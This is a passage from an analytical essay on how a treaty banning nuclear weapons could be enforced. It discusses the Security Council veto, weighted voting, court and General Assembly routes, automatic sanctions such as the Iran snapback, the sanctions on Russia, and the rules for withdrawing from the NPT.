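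They also considered whether the five permanent members might give up the veto and their nuclear weapons together. They did not rule this out, but found it harder to imagine than at least one of the five refusing. If one did refuse, other governments would have to disarm knowing that a permanent member could use its veto to protect itself or an ally.

Each permanent member can also block any amendment to the Charter, including one that would abolish the veto. Under Article 108, an amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the General Assembly and ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members.

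The one time governments changed the Council's membership is a less discouraging precedent. The General Assembly voted in December 1963 to enlarge the Council from eleven members to fifteen, and the amendment took effect in August 1965, according to the United Nations' introduction to the Charter. Of the five permanent members, only China, whose seat the government in Taiwan then held, had voted in favour. All five ratified the change within two years, partly because they did not want to be seen obstructing the newly independent states. However, they gave up much less than they would in a reform of the veto, which the enlargement left unchanged.

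The permanent members could promise not to use the veto, and this would not require amending the UN Charter. In 2015 France and Mexico asked them to refrain from vetoes in cases of mass atrocity, and about a hundred states have supported the idea. The five could write a similar promise into a ban on nuclear weapons. A member that broke the promise would violate the ban, but its veto would still count in the Council. The promise would deter a government that cared about its reputation for keeping agreements, but a state shielding a secret weapons programme would already have put that reputation at risk.

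Disarmament could increase the number of vetoes. India has long campaigned for a permanent seat, and Perkovich and Acton expected it to bargain with its warheads. They wrote that India did not make nuclear weapons a source of power but, since they have become one, would be tempted to trade its own for at least as much influence as China, Britain and France have. If the Council enforced the ban, India would want a veto as well as a seat, because no Indian party could easily accept an arrangement in which China could block enforcement and India could not. Indian diplomats have argued similarly in the debate on Council reform that the veto should be abolished, but that new permanent members should have it as long as the old ones do.

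Pakistan would probably oppose India's membership, ask for equal treatment, or rally other states against the whole package. Perkovich and Acton feared that combining disarmament with Council reform might overload both, but they also thought India could force the issue by refusing to disarm without a seat. They expected that Israel would not bother to ask for one.

India may not want the duties that come with a permanent seat. V. R. Raghavan, a retired Indian general who contributed to the Carnegie volume, wrote that India was unlikely to find it in its interest to join a coalition of enforcers. Perkovich and Acton replied that a permanent member could hardly stay out of enforcement if the Council was responsible for it. Each new veto would also let one more government block Council sanctions against itself and its friends.

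### The Baruch Plan

Proposals to remove the veto for nuclear violations date from the UN's first years. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a revised version of the Acheson–Lilienthal Plan for international control of nuclear activities. His main addition was certain punishment for violators. He told the commission, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the system was working.

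Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded five days later by proposing the opposite order. States would first ban the bomb and destroy existing weapons within three months, and each government would then punish violations under its own laws. The Soviet Union would not accept any weakening of the veto. It had good reason to worry about majority votes, because the United States could count on the support of most UN members in 1946. On 31 December the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution endorsing the proposals.

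Some Americans also thought Baruch had made a mistake. Dean Acheson, the State Department official who had overseen the original plan, believed that the clause on punishment added nothing useful and gave Moscow a reason to refuse. Punishing a great power meant going to war with it, and the other great powers would decide for themselves whether to do that, whatever the Council's voting rules.

Acheson was right about the Soviet Union, and his argument would also hold for the United States or China today. It is weaker where a great power is protecting an ally. The oil cuts proposed in 2022 would not have started a war with Russia or China. Without the veto, the cuts would have become binding, and both countries would have had to comply or openly break the Council's orders. Most potential violators are not great powers, so removing the veto could do a lot of good even if it could never force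 a great power to comply.

### Weighted votes

Ernesto Zedillo, the former Mexican president, accepted the diagnosis in his chapter for the Carnegie volume but complained that Perkovich and Acton had offered no cure. He criticized reforms that only enlarged the Council, since a bigger body would find agreement harder. More members might make its decisions more legitimate, but this would not matter if it made no decisions. He also drew on bargaining theory, which holds that a member with a veto has great power and one without it has little or none. He therefore argued that the five permanent members should moderate the veto and eventually abolish it. In its place, each Council member would have a vote weighted by variables such as GDP and military capacity, and important decisions, including the enforcement of disarmament, would need a supermajority.

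Zedillo gave no formula, but one option is to average a country's share of the members' combined GDP and its share of their combined military spending. For 2024, the International Monetary Fund's GDP figures and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimates of military spending were about $29.2 trillion and $997 billion for the United States, $18.7 trillion and $314 billion for China, $3.6 trillion and $82 billion for Britain, $3.2 trillion and $65 billion for France, and $2.2 trillion and $149 billion for Russia. Among these five, the United States has 51 per cent of the GDP and 62 per cent of the military spending, which gives it a weight of about 57 per cent.

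| Countries that share the votes | United States | China | China and Russia together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five permanent members | 56.7% | 26.2% | 32.8% |
| The five plus Germany, Japan, India and Brazil | 47.2% | 21.5% | 27.0% |
| Every country in the world | 31.6% | 14.2% | 18.0% |

A state or group needs more than 33.3 per cent of the votes to block a two-thirds majority and more than 25 per cent to block a three-quarters majority. The United States could block either on its own in a Council of the current five or an enlarged one. It would fall short of blocking a two-thirds vote only if every country had a share, and then by less than two points. China could block alone only in a three-quarters vote among the five, with about one point to spare. The ten elected members of 2026 have small economies, and adding them would lower the figures in the first row by a point or two at most.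 A year or two of economic growth or rearmament could change the closest of these results.

The oil cuts proposed in 2022 would have passed with a two-thirds threshold, because China and Russia together fall just short of a blocking share, but would have failed with a three-quarters threshold. So Zedillo's system could stop Russia alone from protecting an ally, and perhaps Russia and China together. It would not help against an American violation, because the United States would in effect keep its veto.

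Requiring the accused state to abstain could let one of the other permanent members dominate the vote. If China were accused, the United States would hold 77 per cent of the permanent members' remaining votes, enough for it alone to convict China even if conviction required a three-quarters majority. If the United States were accused, China would hold about 60 per cent, and no majority could form without it. China is unlikely to give up its veto and its warheads for a Council in which the United States could outvote everyone else.

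Capping any one country's voting weight, at 20 per cent for example, would prevent both the American veto and the lopsided trials. But Washington could block the cap under Article 108. Counting military capacity would also be a problem in a disarming world, because a government could gain votes by spending more on its army.

### A separate treaty body

Perkovich and Acton considered leaving the UN Charter unchanged. The treaty banning nuclear weapons could set up its own body to authorise enforcement, with no vetoes, and the permanent members would keep their Security Council vetoes on all other matters. Governments could then negotiate on disarmament without first agreeing on how to reform the Council.

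Perkovich and Acton saw trouble in dividing the work between a treaty body and the Security Council, because nuclear threats do not come separately from others. A state with a secret nuclear plant may also be massing troops on a border, or its neighbour may be. The treaty body might order an embargo while the Council, dealing with the same conflict, wanted supplies to keep flowing. They asked which body would have jurisdiction, and whether a nuclear allegation would always take precedence.

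Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a state's Charter duties override its duties under any other treaty, so the Security Council would prevail if it and a treaty body gave conflicting orders. The Charter also reserves the authorisation of force to the Council, apart from self-defence. A treaty body could therefore order its members to stop trading with a violator, but could not lawfully order them to attack it.

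Within these limits, the design has an advantage that Perkovich and Acton did not mention. Once the treaty body had imposed an embargo, the violator's supporters could overturn it only through a binding Council resolution, which any permanent member could veto.

The ban on chemical weapons provides a small test of whether a treaty's members can act despite a veto. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN-backed team that was identifying who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The following June the treaty's members voted by 82 to 24 to give the job to their own organisation in The Hague. Its investigators went on to name the Syrian air force, and in April 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15. The members had got round the veto to identify the culprit, but the penalty they imposed did little harm to the Syrian government. They might go further over an illegal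 nuclear weapon, but they would face the reluctance that has held back every serious embargo, with or without a veto.

### A court to judge and the Council to act

Zia Mian, a Princeton physicist who works on nuclear disarmament, considered the Council unfair. He argued that it has always decided matters largely by great-power politics rather than due process, and that its permanent members can use it against others and escape it themselves. He proposed that the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, should decide whether a state had broken the ban, and that the Council should enforce the ruling. States could accept the court's jurisdiction in advance under Article 36 of its statute. Alternatively, the International Criminal Court could try leaders for building a nuclear weapon if its members defined that as aggression.

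The proposal deals with disputes over the facts, one of the things that delay enforcement. A court has to treat like cases alike, and governments that distrust American intelligence might trust fifteen judges from different countries. A permanent member could still veto action against an ally after a ruling, but it could no longer claim that the facts were in doubt.

Perkovich and Acton doubted that the International Court of Justice would be quick or effective enough. A full case can take many years. Bosnia sued over genocide in 1993 and got its judgment in 2007. The court can issue urgent orders much faster, but states may not obey them. Ukraine filed a case against Russia two days after the invasion of February 2022, and less than three weeks later, on 16 March, the judges voted 13 to 2 to order Russia to suspend its military operations, which Russia did not do.

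Enforcing a judgment would bring the case back to the Council. Under Article 94 of the Charter, a state that wins a judgment may ask the Council to act if the loser does not comply. The Council may do so "if it deems necessary", but a permanent member can veto the action. In 1986 the court ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. Nicaragua took the judgment to the Council, where the United States vetoed a resolution calling for compliance. Mian noted that the United States had accepted the court's authority until the court ruled against it.

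His plan would work only if the Council had a duty to carry out the court's rulings. That would require amending the Charter, which needs the consent of all five permanent members.

### The General Assembly

Raghavan wanted enforcement power to be "subordinated to the intent of all states represented in the United Nations". He was reacting to selective enforcement by the major powers, which had left states with and without nuclear weapons doubting their good faith. Perkovich and Acton said he had not fully spelled out the idea, and asked how such a system could act reliably and in time. If he meant that every state must agree, all 193 members would have a veto, instead of five. A more workable reading is that the General Assembly, where every member has one vote and none has a veto, should decide on enforcement or at least approve it.

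When a veto stops the Security Council from dealing with a threat to the peace, the General Assembly can meet in emergency session and recommend collective measures, including the use of force if there has been a breach of the peace. The Assembly set up this procedure in November 1950 with its Uniting for Peace resolution, after the Soviet Union had begun to block Council action on the Korean War. Any nine Council members can call the session, and permanent members cannot veto the call because it is a procedural vote. However, the Assembly can only recommend measures, so states do not have to comply.

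Russia's invasion of Ukraine tested this procedure against a permanent member. Russia vetoed a Council resolution on 25 February 2022, the day after the invasion began. Two days later the Council called an emergency session of the General Assembly over Russia's objection, and on 2 March the Assembly demanded by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions, that Russia withdraw. The procedure took five days, which was fast by the standards of the Council's action on Iran or North Korea, and quick enough to matter against a violator that needed months to finish a weapon.

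Russia did not withdraw. The Assembly repeated its demand a year later, again with 141 votes, but fewer states supported resolutions that imposed consequences on Russia. Only 93 voted to suspend it from the Human Rights Council in April 2022, and 94 voted that November for a register of war damage that Russia should pay for.

An emergency session of the General Assembly has worked against permanent members once, in 1956. Britain and France vetoed the Council's resolutions on their attack on Egypt, the Assembly demanded a ceasefire, and the two countries withdrew within weeks. But the United States supported the Assembly and was withholding the financial help Britain needed to defend the pound.

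Since April 2022 the Assembly has also had to debate every veto within ten working days. Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* (2022), a briefing by a research group that follows the Council, noted that the vetoes on North Korea would lead to the first of these debates, on 8 June. China and Russia defended their votes there in front of the other members, but Russia still vetoed the renewal of the expert panel two years later.

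The measures that hurt Russia most after 2022 came from governments acting without the Security Council. The United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and others froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves and restricted its trade. The General Assembly's votes helped them argue that they were defending a common rule, though most of the 141 states that had condemned the invasion imposed no sanctions. In February 2025 the United States joined Russia in voting against a Ukrainian resolution at the Assembly, which passed with 93 votes.

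## Automatic sanctions and penalties for withdrawal

Governments could choose whether to join the sanctions on Russia. Automatic enforcement of a nuclear weapons ban would remove that choice. Governments would agree on the penalties when they signed the ban, and an official finding of a violation would trigger those penalties without another vote.

In Perkovich and Acton's version, the treaty would define in advance which activities show that a state is trying to acquire nuclear weapons. Once the inspectorate found a state engaged in them, every other state would have to freeze investment in that country, stop selling it arms and cut other trade. If the finding concerned the undeclared enrichment plant, banks and shipping companies would have to stop dealing with its owner even if their governments did not think the plant dangerous. The violator's allies could still dispute the evidence before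 the finding, but they could no longer argue that the breach was minor or that trade mattered more, because they would have conceded those points when they signed the treaty.

### Why governments would hesitate

Perkovich and Acton expected the idea to be "politically explosive" whether or not governments accepted it. Governments usually want to judge each case on its circumstances, especially when the response could put their own troops at risk.

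American experience offers some evidence that automatic sanctions can be imposed promptly yet fail to deter a nuclear test or stay in force. In 1994 Congress required the president to cut off aid, arms sales and credits to any country outside the five recognised nuclear-weapon states that tested a nuclear device, and left him almost no room to waive the penalties. India tested in May 1998, Pakistan followed later that month, and President Clinton imposed the sanctions on each within days. By mid-July Congress had exempted farm credits because American wheat growers feared losing the Pakistani market. In October it let the president waive most of the other sanctions for a year. In September 2001, when Washington wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, President Bush lifted the remaining test sanctions on both countries.

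False accusations are another worry. Suppose inspectors examine 190 states a year and wrongly find a violation in one case in a thousand. The chance of at least one false finding is then about 17 per cent in any year and about 85 per cent over a decade. These figures are only illustrative, but the lower standard of proof that Perkovich and Acton wanted would raise the error rate. Governments can now ignore a finding they disbelieve, but under automatic enforcement an innocent state would lose its trade while it tried to prove that it had no secret plant. Perkovich and Acton added that a state might fear punishment for starting to rebuild its own weapons in response to a real threat.

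If the violator had one of the world's largest economies, its trading partners would expect it to retaliate against sanctions. An automatic rule would let them say they had no choice but to impose the sanctions, but Perkovich and Acton doubted that this excuse would stop a powerful state from retaliating.

A government's domestic opponents could say that case-by-case enforcement was too weak to justify scrapping the last warheads, but they could also criticize the government for accepting automatic penalties that might be used against its own country. Perkovich and Acton concluded that states would probably not agree on strong automatic measures, and that enforcement would therefore depend on relations among the major powers.

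Israel could lose most from a slow response, so it has the strongest reason to want sanctions to be certain, while a large trading power with several friends under suspicion has the strongest reason to want discretion over whether to impose them. The ban would need both states to sign it.

### Rules adopted before anyone breaks them

Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the IAEA's safeguards department from 1999 to 2005, wanted the Security Council to do the hard part in advance. He pointed out that the IAEA's board had declared North Korea in noncompliance every year for ten years and that no additional penalty had followed. Goldschmidt (2006), in *The Urgent Need to Strengthen the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, proposed a single binding resolution that named no country. Whenever the IAEA found a state in noncompliance, three things would happen:

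- Inspectors would gain access to all places, data and people until the agency concluded that the state had nothing left undeclared.
- The state would have sixty days to sign a new safeguards agreement, of a type that stays in force even if a state leaves the NPT.
- The state would have to suspend enrichment, reprocessing and related work for ten years, and the Council could extend the suspension by ten years at a time. It could end early if suppliers had cut off a power station's fuel for political reasons.

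Goldschmidt insisted that none of these measures was a sanction. He said they would establish the facts, limit the damage and give diplomacy more time. Trade penalties work by persuading a government to stop, which can take years. If a state obeys a demand to halt enrichment, the halt directly lengthens the time it needs to build a weapon. Iran, however, kept enriching after the Security Council demanded in July 2006 that it suspend the work.

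Two years later, Goldschmidt (2008) proposed a weaker text. *Saving the NPT and the Nonproliferation Regime*, his testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, included a draft resolution with escalating steps. After a finding of noncompliance, the Security Council would order wider access for inspectors. If the IAEA could not report within sixty days that the state was cooperating fully, the Council would order the state to suspend enrichment and reprocessing. If the state still refused, all countries would have to stop supplying it with military equipment. At each step, however, the Council "shall forthwith adopt a specific resolution", which any permanent member could veto. Goldschmidt accepted that the plan needed the support of all five permanent members. He hoped Russia would support it because Vladimir Putin had said that he favoured a stronger non-proliferation regime.

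Bennett Ramberg, an American analyst who had served in the State Department under the first President Bush, proposed a timetable of escalating penalties in *How to Halt the Spread of Nukes* (2009). The Council would endorse the timetable in advance, and it would start once the IAEA had found a serious breach and the violator had failed to correct it by a deadline. In week 1 the Council would demand that the violator reverse course within two weeks. All international commerce with the country would stop in week 3, and commercial flights would stop in week 5. A naval and air blockade would follow in week 7 and military action in week 9.

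The case of Iran shows how much time automatic penalties could save. The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006, 52 months after the exposure of Iran's secret enrichment plant and 15 months after the IAEA board found Iran in noncompliance in September 2005. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2018) described the wait for a binding resolution as the loss of "three crucial years" that made the situation practically irreversible. Automatic penalties could have removed most of the 15 months after the finding, but they would not have shortened the 37 months before it.

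### Ford's objections

Christopher Ford, an American lawyer and diplomat who attended the IAEA board's meetings on Iran from 2003, sympathised with both proposals in *The Promise and Problems of Security Council "Automaticity"* (2009) but worried about them "a lot". At first he wondered whether the Council could lawfully use its Chapter VII powers against a violator that did not yet exist, but he found no persuasive reason why it could not. Goldschmidt had cited as precedents the 2001 and 2004 resolutions that required all states to act against terrorism and to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. Neither resolution imposes automatic penalties on a government that disobeys.

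Ford's main objection was political. Under an automatic rule, the Council could stop the penalties only if all five permanent members consented. The decision to punish a particular country would pass to the IAEA's board, which Ford thought unfit to make it. By his account, the Iranian case had politicised a professional technical body, and the board took more than three years to report Iran to the Council.

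Ford, who was an official of the Bush administration, puts much of the blame on European diplomats and on the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei. A more generous reading is that the Europeans held back the referral to protect their talks with Iran, which suspended enrichment for part of that time. On either reading, governments delayed the finding because they cared about its consequences, and they would have more reason to delay if it led straight to an embargo. Goldschmidt complained that the board had also failed to report breaches by South Korea and Egypt, neither of which faced a timetable like Ramberg's.

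Moving the decision to the board would still help, because a permanent member could protect an ally there only by persuading enough of the 35 governors. That is harder than vetoing a Security Council resolution, though a great power could sometimes do it by offering aid and trade.

Ford also objected to Ramberg's condition that the violator must have failed to correct its breach. When inspectors discovered an Iranian site, he wrote, Iran would often clean it up or raze it before letting them in, and so on paper it had corrected the breach. Ford compared this to letting a burglar who is caught keep the goods if he pays for them. The ten-year halt that Goldschmidt proposed in 2006 would largely meet this objection, because it would last whether or not the state cooperated. His 2008 draft would not meet it, because a state that let inspectors in within sixty days could go on enriching.

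Ford expected Russia and China to reject any rule that took away their power to protect a country such as Iran. He thought the Council might accept wider inspection powers but little else. Six years later Russia and China accepted an automatic penalty, though only for one country.

### Snapback

In July 2015 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2231. It endorsed a deal in which Iran limited its nuclear programme, and it ended the UN sanctions that the Council had imposed on Iran since 2006. The other parties to the deal were the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. The Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions without facing a Russian or Chinese veto, so the resolution contained a procedure that became known as snapback:

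1. A state taking part in the deal notifies the Council that Iran has seriously failed to keep its commitments.
2. Within thirty days the Council votes on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one in the first ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the Council does not adopt that resolution, six earlier sanctions resolutions come back into force at midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

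Any permanent member could bring the sanctions back by vetoing the resolution in step 2. This reversed the effect of the veto, as Ford had described in 2009. Russia and China accepted the procedure for sanctions they had already voted for, against a country that was not a permanent member, and for only ten years. It was due to lapse on 18 October 2025.

| Design | Who sets it off | What follows | Could one permanent member block it? |
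|---|---|---|---|
| Goldschmidt, 2006 | IAEA, by a finding of noncompliance | Wider inspections, lasting safeguards, ten-year halt to fuel-cycle work | No |
| Goldschmidt, 2008 | IAEA, by a finding of noncompliance | Wider inspections, then a halt to fuel-cycle work, then an arms embargo | Yes, at each step |
| Ramberg, 2009 | IAEA, if the violator does not correct the breach | Embargo, blockade and military action by week 9 | No |
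| Snapback, 2015 | Any state taking part in the Iran deal | Earlier UN sanctions return after thirty days | No |

The United States was the first to try it. President Trump had pulled out of the deal in May 2018, and the title of his memorandum referred to "ceasing" U.S. participation. In August 2020 his administration notified the Council anyway, arguing that Resolution 2231 still listed the United States by name as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen members wrote to object. The Council's president, Indonesia, declined to act, and no vote took place. Washington declared the sanctions restored on 19 September, but hardly any other government applied them, and the UN Secretary-General said he could not proceed while the legal position was uncertain. The Biden administration withdrew the notification in February 2021.

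Britain, France and Germany, which had never left the deal, notified the Council on 28 August 2025. Iran had gone far beyond the deal's limits on enrichment in the years after the American withdrawal. On 12 June, the day before Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, the IAEA's board had found Iran in noncompliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. The three governments offered to postpone snapback for up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and resumed talks with the United States. They did not think Iran had met these terms.

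On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria voted for it, nine members voted against and two abstained. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay and lost by the same margin. Sanctions returned at midnight GMT at the end of 27 September, 108 days after the board's finding. In 2005 and 2006, 15 months had passed between the board's finding and sanctions.

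Russia and China refused to recognise the result. They argued that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves by keeping sanctions they should have lifted in 2023, and had skipped the deal's dispute procedure. On 18 October the two countries and Iran told the UN that Resolution 2231 and all its provisions had expired.

States have applied the restored UN sanctions on Iran unevenly. Formally, Iran again faces an arms embargo, a ban on enrichment and on work on missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and asset freezes on listed people and organisations. The UN Secretariat put the old names back on its list. The European Union and Britain restored their own measures within days, and the EU's went well beyond the UN's, banning imports of Iranian oil and freezing central bank assets. Russia and China opposed reviving the committee and expert panel that used to supervise the UN sanctions,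 and neither body was operating at the end of 2025. China kept buying most of Iran's exported oil, a trade the UN resolutions had never banned. American sanctions have penalised that trade since 2018, so it is difficult to say how much economic harm the restored sanctions did by themselves.

The sanctions' effect on inspections is clearer. Iran and the IAEA had agreed in Cairo on 9 September on how inspections would resume, but after the sanctions returned, Iran said the agreement no longer applied. Some members of its parliament called for leaving the NPT. Inspectors still could not verify what had happened to Iran's enriched uranium.

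Snapback prevented a veto from blocking the return of sanctions, but it did not ensure compliance. The failed US attempt in 2020 also showed that a state cannot use such a procedure if nearly everyone else thinks it has lost the right to. A treaty banning nuclear weapons would have to specify who may trigger the penalties, and whether a party that has broken or left the treaty may do so. The thirty-day wait could also be too long, because a state that already had highly enriched uranium might turn it into a weapon sooner.

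A snapback mechanism for a nuclear-weapon-free world would need existing sanctions to restore. The Security Council could adopt a full set against every nuclear-armed state, suspend each state's sanctions as it disarmed, and let any party revive them against a violator. The United States, Russia and China would then have to vote for sanctions on themselves and give their rivals the power to revive them, which none of them had to do in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal.

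### What heavy sanctions did to a great power

The UN has never imposed sanctions on a permanent member of the Security Council. The closest precedent is the sanctions that a Western-led coalition has imposed on Russia since February 2022. The parallel is imperfect because Russia was sanctioned for an invasion rather than for rearming, and it had nuclear weapons throughout. The case does show how much economic pressure a large country can bear.

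Within about a week the coalition had frozen Russia's foreign reserves, agreed to cut seven Russian banks off from SWIFT, the main messaging system for international payments, and restricted sales of advanced chips and other technology. It acted more slowly on measures that would cost it more. The EU's ban on seaborne Russian crude oil took effect only on 5 December 2022, more than nine months after the invasion. On the same day the G7 countries barred their shippers and insurers from handling Russian crude sold above $60 a barrel.

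The International Monetary Fund forecast in April 2022 that Russia's economy would shrink by 8.5 per cent that year. According to Rosstat, the Russian statistics agency, it shrank by between 1 and 2 per cent, then grew by about 4 per cent in both 2023 and 2024. Before the invasion, the IMF had expected growth of 2.8 per cent in 2022 and 2.1 per cent in 2023. Russian output in 2023 was only about 2 per cent below the level implied by that forecast.

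That comparison makes Russia look better off than it was, because tanks and shells count as output but do not improve anyone's living standards. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that military spending rose from under 4 per cent of GDP in 2021 to about 7 per cent in 2024. The central bank raised its interest rate to 21 per cent in October 2024 to contain inflation, and growth slowed to about 1 per cent in 2025. The finance ministry's income from oil and gas fell by about a quarter in 2023, recovered in 2024 and fell by about a quarter again in 2025. Sanctions were one of several causes, which also included lower oil prices. They made the war more expensive, but had not made Russia stop it by the end of 2025.

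Russia shifted trade from the EU to China and India. According to the European Commission, the EU's trade in goods with Russia fell from €258 billion in 2021 to €68 billion in 2024. China's customs figures show its trade with Russia rising from $147 billion to $245 billion over the same period. The share of India's crude bought from Russia rose from about 2 per cent before the war to more than a third.

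Russia also got round the bans that remained. It assembled a "shadow fleet" of old tankers with obscure owners and non-Western insurance to carry oil sold above the price cap. Western exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan jumped in 2022, and economists at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development found that part of the increase was probably being re-exported to Russia. The Kyiv School of Economics, which campaigns for tighter sanctions, estimated that Russia's imports of the components most useful for weapons were only about 10 per cent below pre-sanctions levels in the first ten months of 2023. Many came through China and Hong Kong.

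Russia retaliated mainly by cutting gas supplies. It had supplied about 45 per cent of the EU's gas imports in 2021. In March 2022 Putin ordered "unfriendly" countries to pay in roubles, and Russia cut off Poland and Bulgaria in April when they refused, then Finland, the Netherlands and Denmark. It reduced the flow through Nord Stream, its main pipeline to Germany, to 40 per cent of capacity in June and 20 per cent in July, and stopped it at the end of August. European wholesale gas prices briefly passed €300 per megawatt-hour that month, more than ten times their usual level before the crisis. According to Bruegel, a research institute in Brussels, EU governments set aside about €650 billion between September 2021 and early 2023 to protect households and firms from high energy prices.

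Europe paid more for gas and kept the sanctions. By 2023 Russia's share of Europe's gas imports had fallen to about 15 per cent, and in January 2026 the EU adopted a law to end imports of Russian gas by late 2027. Perkovich and Acton were right to expect retaliation, but Russia lost its best customer by retaliating. Europe could bear the loss of Russian gas because it had months to find other suppliers and the money to outbid poorer buyers.

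Fear of reprisal still limited what Europe did. In December 2025 EU leaders dropped a plan to fund a loan to Ukraine from the frozen Russian reserves. Belgium, where most of the money is held, feared facing Russian claims alone, and Russia's central bank had already sued in Moscow. The leaders borrowed €90 billion on the markets instead.

The same month, the EU used emergency powers to keep the reserves frozen until it decided otherwise. Previously, the freeze expired every six months unless all 27 members renewed it, which gave Hungary a regular chance to bargain.

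An embargo binding on every state would in principle have hurt Russia much more, since China and India would have had to take part. But China's record on UN sanctions against North Korea suggests that it would have applied such an embargo loosely, especially since Russia is more useful to it than North Korea is. In the model used earlier, Russia resembles the violator that loses only 5 when others respond, so sanctions alone would rarely deter it.

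China would be harder to punish than Russia. In April 2025, after the United States raised its tariffs, China restricted exports of seven rare-earth metals used in magnets, and within weeks carmakers on three continents halted some production. By November the two governments had agreed to a truce in which both eased their measures. No one could replace Chinese magnets as quickly as Europe replaced Russian gas, which took most of a year.

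### Leaving the treaty

A violator may try to escape the penalties by leaving the treaty. Article X of the NPT lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and describe those events.

The extent of the right to withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty is disputed. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005) called the right qualified, and Bunn and Rhinelander traced its limits to the 1967 negotiations. American and Soviet drafters copied the withdrawal clause of the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, then added requirements that a withdrawing state notify the Security Council and give its reasons. Brazil complained that these additions narrowed the right to leave. The Soviet delegate agreed, but said the Council's responsibility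 for peace justified them. Bunn and Rhinelander concluded that the Council could even forbid a withdrawal.

Mutalov argues that North Korea's 1993 reasons for withdrawal did not meet the treaty's own test, because American military exercises with South Korea were unrelated to the treaty's subject and the proper way to contest the IAEA's demands was to consult the agency. Goldschmidt (2020), in *Dealing Preventively with NPT Withdrawal*, thought it impossible to deny states the right to withdraw and wanted to make them reluctant to use it. The two positions are fairly close, since the treaty lets a state judge its own reasons, but the Council can still treat the withdrawal as a threat to peace if no permanent member objects.

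Specialists call it "dishonourable withdrawal" when a state leaves a treaty to escape its obligations. North Korea did this after inspectors had caught it breaking them. A state could also import reactors and fuel for peaceful purposes, withdraw, and use them to make bombs. The standard safeguards agreement does not prevent this because, as Goldschmidt (2015) noted, it does not cover what happens to inspections after a state withdraws.

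Perkovich and Acton asked whether a ban on nuclear weapons should allow withdrawal at all. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons, has no withdrawal clause. The argument for omitting one is stronger for a nuclear ban than for the NPT, because all parties would have the same obligations and none could counterbalance a state that left. But all recent arms-control treaties have had a withdrawal clause, and Perkovich and Acton doubted that national leaders would sign a ban without one. They preferred a treaty that would spell out the permitted grounds for withdrawal, require long consultations, and forbid withdrawal by any state found in noncompliance.

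Several proposals would raise the price of leaving:

- Robert Einhorn, a former US assistant secretary of state, would make a departing state first accept inspections as intrusive as those in Iraq in late 2002. Perkovich and Acton thought that states would refuse this today but might accept it as part of abolition.
- Goldschmidt wanted a resolution declaring that withdrawal after a finding of noncompliance is a threat to international peace. The state would have to freeze the material and equipment that it had acquired under safeguards, and the IAEA would supervise their removal.
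- He also wanted suppliers to sell nuclear goods only under safeguards that outlast membership of the treaty.
- France proposed that a state which leaves should stay responsible for earlier breaches and return what it had imported. Germany wanted everything that a state had obtained as a member to remain under inspection.

None of these measures would have hurt North Korea much. According to Bunn and Rhinelander, it made its plutonium in a reactor copied from a published British design, and the uranium probably came largely from its own mines. Taking back imports works best against a state that has bought most of its industry abroad. An extra inspection before withdrawal would matter more for a former nuclear power with its own plants.

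Governments have adopted almost none of these measures. Ford, in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*, found only one collective step, Resolution 1887 of 2009, which "encouraged" suppliers to ask for their goods back and "urged" them to insist on permanent safeguards. He accused Russia and China of tolerating the spread of nuclear weapons where it mainly troubled the United States. He also wrote that many non-aligned states saw the NPT as unfair and did not want to lock themselves further into it. A ban that applied equally to every state would remove much of that objection. But great powers might still tolerate violations after disarmament, because a state that troubled a rival could still be useful to them.

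Even when the Council acts, a determined state can ignore it. In October 2006 the Council demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal and, in binding language, ordered it to follow the safeguards rules as if it were still a member. Mutalov notes that North Korea has defied both instructions ever since.

Ford therefore proposed that willing governments act through their own laws. A state's withdrawal after a violation would trigger mandatory national sanctions, and allies would declare in advance that such a withdrawal threatened them all. This would avoid the Security Council veto, but the coalition would be the one that sanctioned Russia in 2022, without China or India. The American experience with sanctions on India and Pakistan in 1998 also suggests that legislators would soon make exceptions.

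Great powers have usually left arms-control treaties without penalty. The United States gave notice and withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and from the one banning intermediate-range missiles in 2019. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, although the treaty had no provision for suspension. In each case the other side responded by dropping its own limits or halting cooperation, the kind of restorative response that Iklé thought too weak to deter.

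Ford did not want to prevent every withdrawal. He asked whether anyone could in good conscience tell Estonia, Poland or Taiwan to stay disarmed if its protectors had abandoned it and a stronger neighbour was about to invade. In support, he wrote that the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion had declared the use of nuclear weapons lawful when a state's survival is at stake. This overstated the opinion, in which the judges said they could not decide whether such use would be lawful or unlawful.

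His question is still a good one, since losing its trade would hardly deter a state in that position. Ford's answer was to keep American alliances strong enough that no ally would ever need to leave the treaty. Perkovich and Acton similarly argued that governments would accept a ban without a withdrawal clause only if they trusted the Security Council to stop others from leaving illegally and to protect their own vital interests.

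## Great-power guarantees and a concert of powers

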